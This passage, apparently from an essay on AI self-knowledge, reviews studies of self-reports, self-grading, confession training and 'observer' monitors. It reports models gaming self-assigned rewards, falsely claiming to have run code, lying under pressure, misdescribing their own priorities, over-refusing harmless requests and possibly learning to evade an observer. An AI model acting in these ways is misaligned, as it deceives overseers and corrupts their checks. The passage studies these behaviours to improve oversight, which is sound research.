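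Agolli suggests a way to look for such a signal. Researchers could strengthen or weaken a candidate signal while holding the warning fixed, and see whether the agent changes what it keeps without changing its self-assessment. They could then hold the signal fixed and vary the evaluator's record, which should change only the self-assessment. Without such evidence, a developer has little reason to assume a system is better placed than Lobelia, and the veto is a sensible default when mistakes are serious.

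### Why agreement is a poor target

Another of Agolli's cases looks the same from outside but needs the opposite correction. An auditing agent concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. It should drop the conclusion, whereas in the security case the self-assessment was wrong.

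A rule based only on whether the self-assessment and the decisions disagree can't distinguish these cases. To prove this, Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the self-assessment rejects all 1,000, and the agent keeps 140. Of those 140, 95 are well-founded in the first group and 45 in the second. The veto lowers the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. Making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps would raise the number of correct self-assessment verdicts from 900 to 950 in the first group and lower it from 900 to 850 in the second.

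Training that rewards agreement between an agent's self-assessment and its decisions has the same weakness. It might improve the decisions, or it might just train the agent to approve of them, in which case the self-assessment would no longer help identify the conclusions that need checking.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, observed something similar in two small models that graded their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external measure of quality set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect on the reward, they still overrated their summaries, but the average gap between grade and accuracy was 0.55 instead of 0.92.

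### Training reports and behaviour to match

Ordinary training scores each of a model's answers separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for behaving differently from how it describes itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also reward consistency between answers. They would combine this with data or rewards from outside the model, because consistency alone is too easy to achieve, for example by refusing every request and saying so.

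Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model described how it handled a type of request, such as one for hate speech, and separately responded to actual requests. A panel of AI judges scored whether the responses followed the description, and training could then change either the description or the responses.

Training that changed the descriptions made them much more informative. When another model used them to write requests that the trained model should refuse if its description was accurate, the trained model refused 92%, up from 36% before training. Training that changed the behaviour instead cut the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The descriptions didn't improve, and an outside model predicted refusals less accurately with them than without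 them.

If clients want quiet, the developer of the flat-picking assistant should train it to recommend quiet flats, because correcting only its self-description to an honest "I put daylight first" would still leave them in a flat above the bus stop.

In early versions of the method, the model often learned the shortcut of saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is compatible with almost any behaviour. An assistant could similarly learn to say that it recommends whatever suits the client. Pres and colleagues avoided this by asking for specific conditions and adding other rewards. They also needed to test both requests the model would refuse and requests it would comply with.

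### When the training labels go out of date

Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' self-reports by training them on correct ones. But this training can also change how a model behaves, so that the reports it learned from are no longer true of it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model describes its old or new behaviour.

In one study, researchers had Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained it to predict these changes, with a penalty for drifting from its original answers, though it still drifted a little. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. It did so 82% of the time on a task of judging who was in the wrong in a personal story,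 and 63% of the time on one of predicting refusals. The model had never seen an explanation based on its new behaviour.

Without the penalty, the model drifted much further, and its self-descriptions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B in *Strangers to Themselves* changed a lot during training, and its self-descriptions partly matched its earlier behaviour.

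Guo and colleagues suspected that a model learns to consult its own behaviour only if most of the explanations it trains on are true of it at the time. When they falsified some of the explanations, the effect appeared if at least 70% were true but not at 60%. However, it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model, whose explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases at the start, so the threshold can't fully explain the effect. Accuracy was lower with Llama's explanations (69%) than with Qwen's own (88%).

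When the researchers altered the model's internal states in ways that changed its answer, its explanation tended to change too. The effects on the answer and the explanation correlated at .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. So the explanations seem to draw on some of the same internal states as the decisions, which the self-assessment in Agolli's example cannot do.

This makes the method promising for the flat-picking assistant. But each model in the study learned to explain the effect of only one type of cue, in answer to one form of question, whereas the assistant weighs rent, noise, light and distance together. The method also needs the model's behaviour to vary, because a model whose answer never depends on the cue can learn to say "no change" every time.

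### Side effects of training a model to talk about itself

Training a model to talk about itself differently can change more than its self-descriptions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned from about 340 reactions written from the point of view of someone with one belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never stated the belief.

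The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On questions about coping, memory and other matters that the training hadn't covered, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift.

The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer correctly. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, the two versions got about equally many questions right, so the "incapable" models hadn't lost knowledge.

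A developer might want to train the flat-picking assistant on hundreds of modest statements such as "I often can't tell why I chose a flat". Wu and colleagues' result is a reason to check afterwards whether the assistant still recommends flats when it has good grounds to. The result is only indirect evidence, because accurate statements about one limitation differ from reactions written to express a general sense of failure. The shift they found also shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the models no longer played the role they had in training.

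### Training models to confess

In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises. After its main answer, a model writes a separate confession about whether it misbehaved. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the main answer did on the task, so a model that cheated on a coding test loses no reward by admitting it. The models seldom failed to confess misbehaviour. Africa and Ting similarly separated the grade from their task reward.

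But a confession requires self-knowledge as well as honesty. The flat-picking assistant sincerely believes that it puts quiet first, so an honest report from it would not mention the conflict. Rewarding honest confessions would help only if the training also taught the assistant something about its own weighting.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of several bad traits they hadn't been trained to have. For four traits, including inventing citations and self-promotion, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. Still, confessions, like denials, need to be checked against behaviour.

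*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to build this check into training. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant, so it can draw on the processing behind the assistant's answers. They trained it to answer questions about the assistant and graded its answers against what the assistant did. The observer has no incentive to flatter or agree with the assistant.

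The tests covered five kinds of behaviour the observer hadn't trained on, including lying under pressure and claiming to have run code that never ran. On average, the observer had a 91% chance of rating a random case of the behaviour above a random innocent one. Asking the assistant directly scored 78%, or 86% after general honesty training. Training the observer also improved the assistant's answers about itself, to 89%.

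Two larger models that trained on the same data but didn't share the assistant's network scored only 68% and 65%, which suggests that inside access helped the observer. But another outside model scored 83% just by reading the transcripts, so the training may have suited those two badly. The study covered only one model and yes-or-no questions, and one test had only 40 items. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

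### Matching the response to the finding

A judge who has investigated the flat-picking assistant can choose among six responses, and may need more than one.

| What the judge has found | Response | What the response requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports on some subject are often false | Discount its reports on that subject | Evidence of unreliability |
| Its reports and decisions seem to differ, but the record is too thin to be sure | Test its behaviour on cases where the stated and actual rules disagree | Grounds for doubt |
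| Its decisions use good information that its self-assessment lacks | Give the self-assessment access, and keep its independent checks | Evidence about the cases where the two disagree |
| Its decisions break the norm, or its reports misdescribe them | Retrain whichever is wrong, and score the result against an outside record | Evidence of which one is wrong |
| Its self-assessment rejects a conclusion, and a mistake would be costly | Require outside verification before anyone acts on the conclusion | Evidence of unreliability, and an estimate of the cost |
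| The developer could and should have found the error | Hold the developer to account | A verdict of blame |

The first five responses don't require blaming the agent, so the judge can choose them without deciding whether software can be to blame for anything. Likewise, even if Lobelia's upbringing excused her for ignoring the doctor, her friends would have good reason to check her conclusions.

Some ways of holding the developer to account don't require blame either. A regulator needs to show only that the assistant's descriptions of its own priorities are unreliable to order the developer to publish a comparison of the assistant's stated and measured weights, or to stop the assistant from giving those descriptions until the two match. To condemn the developer for negligence, the regulator would also have to show that the developer could and should have made the comparison before releasing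 the assistant, and that it has no good excuse.
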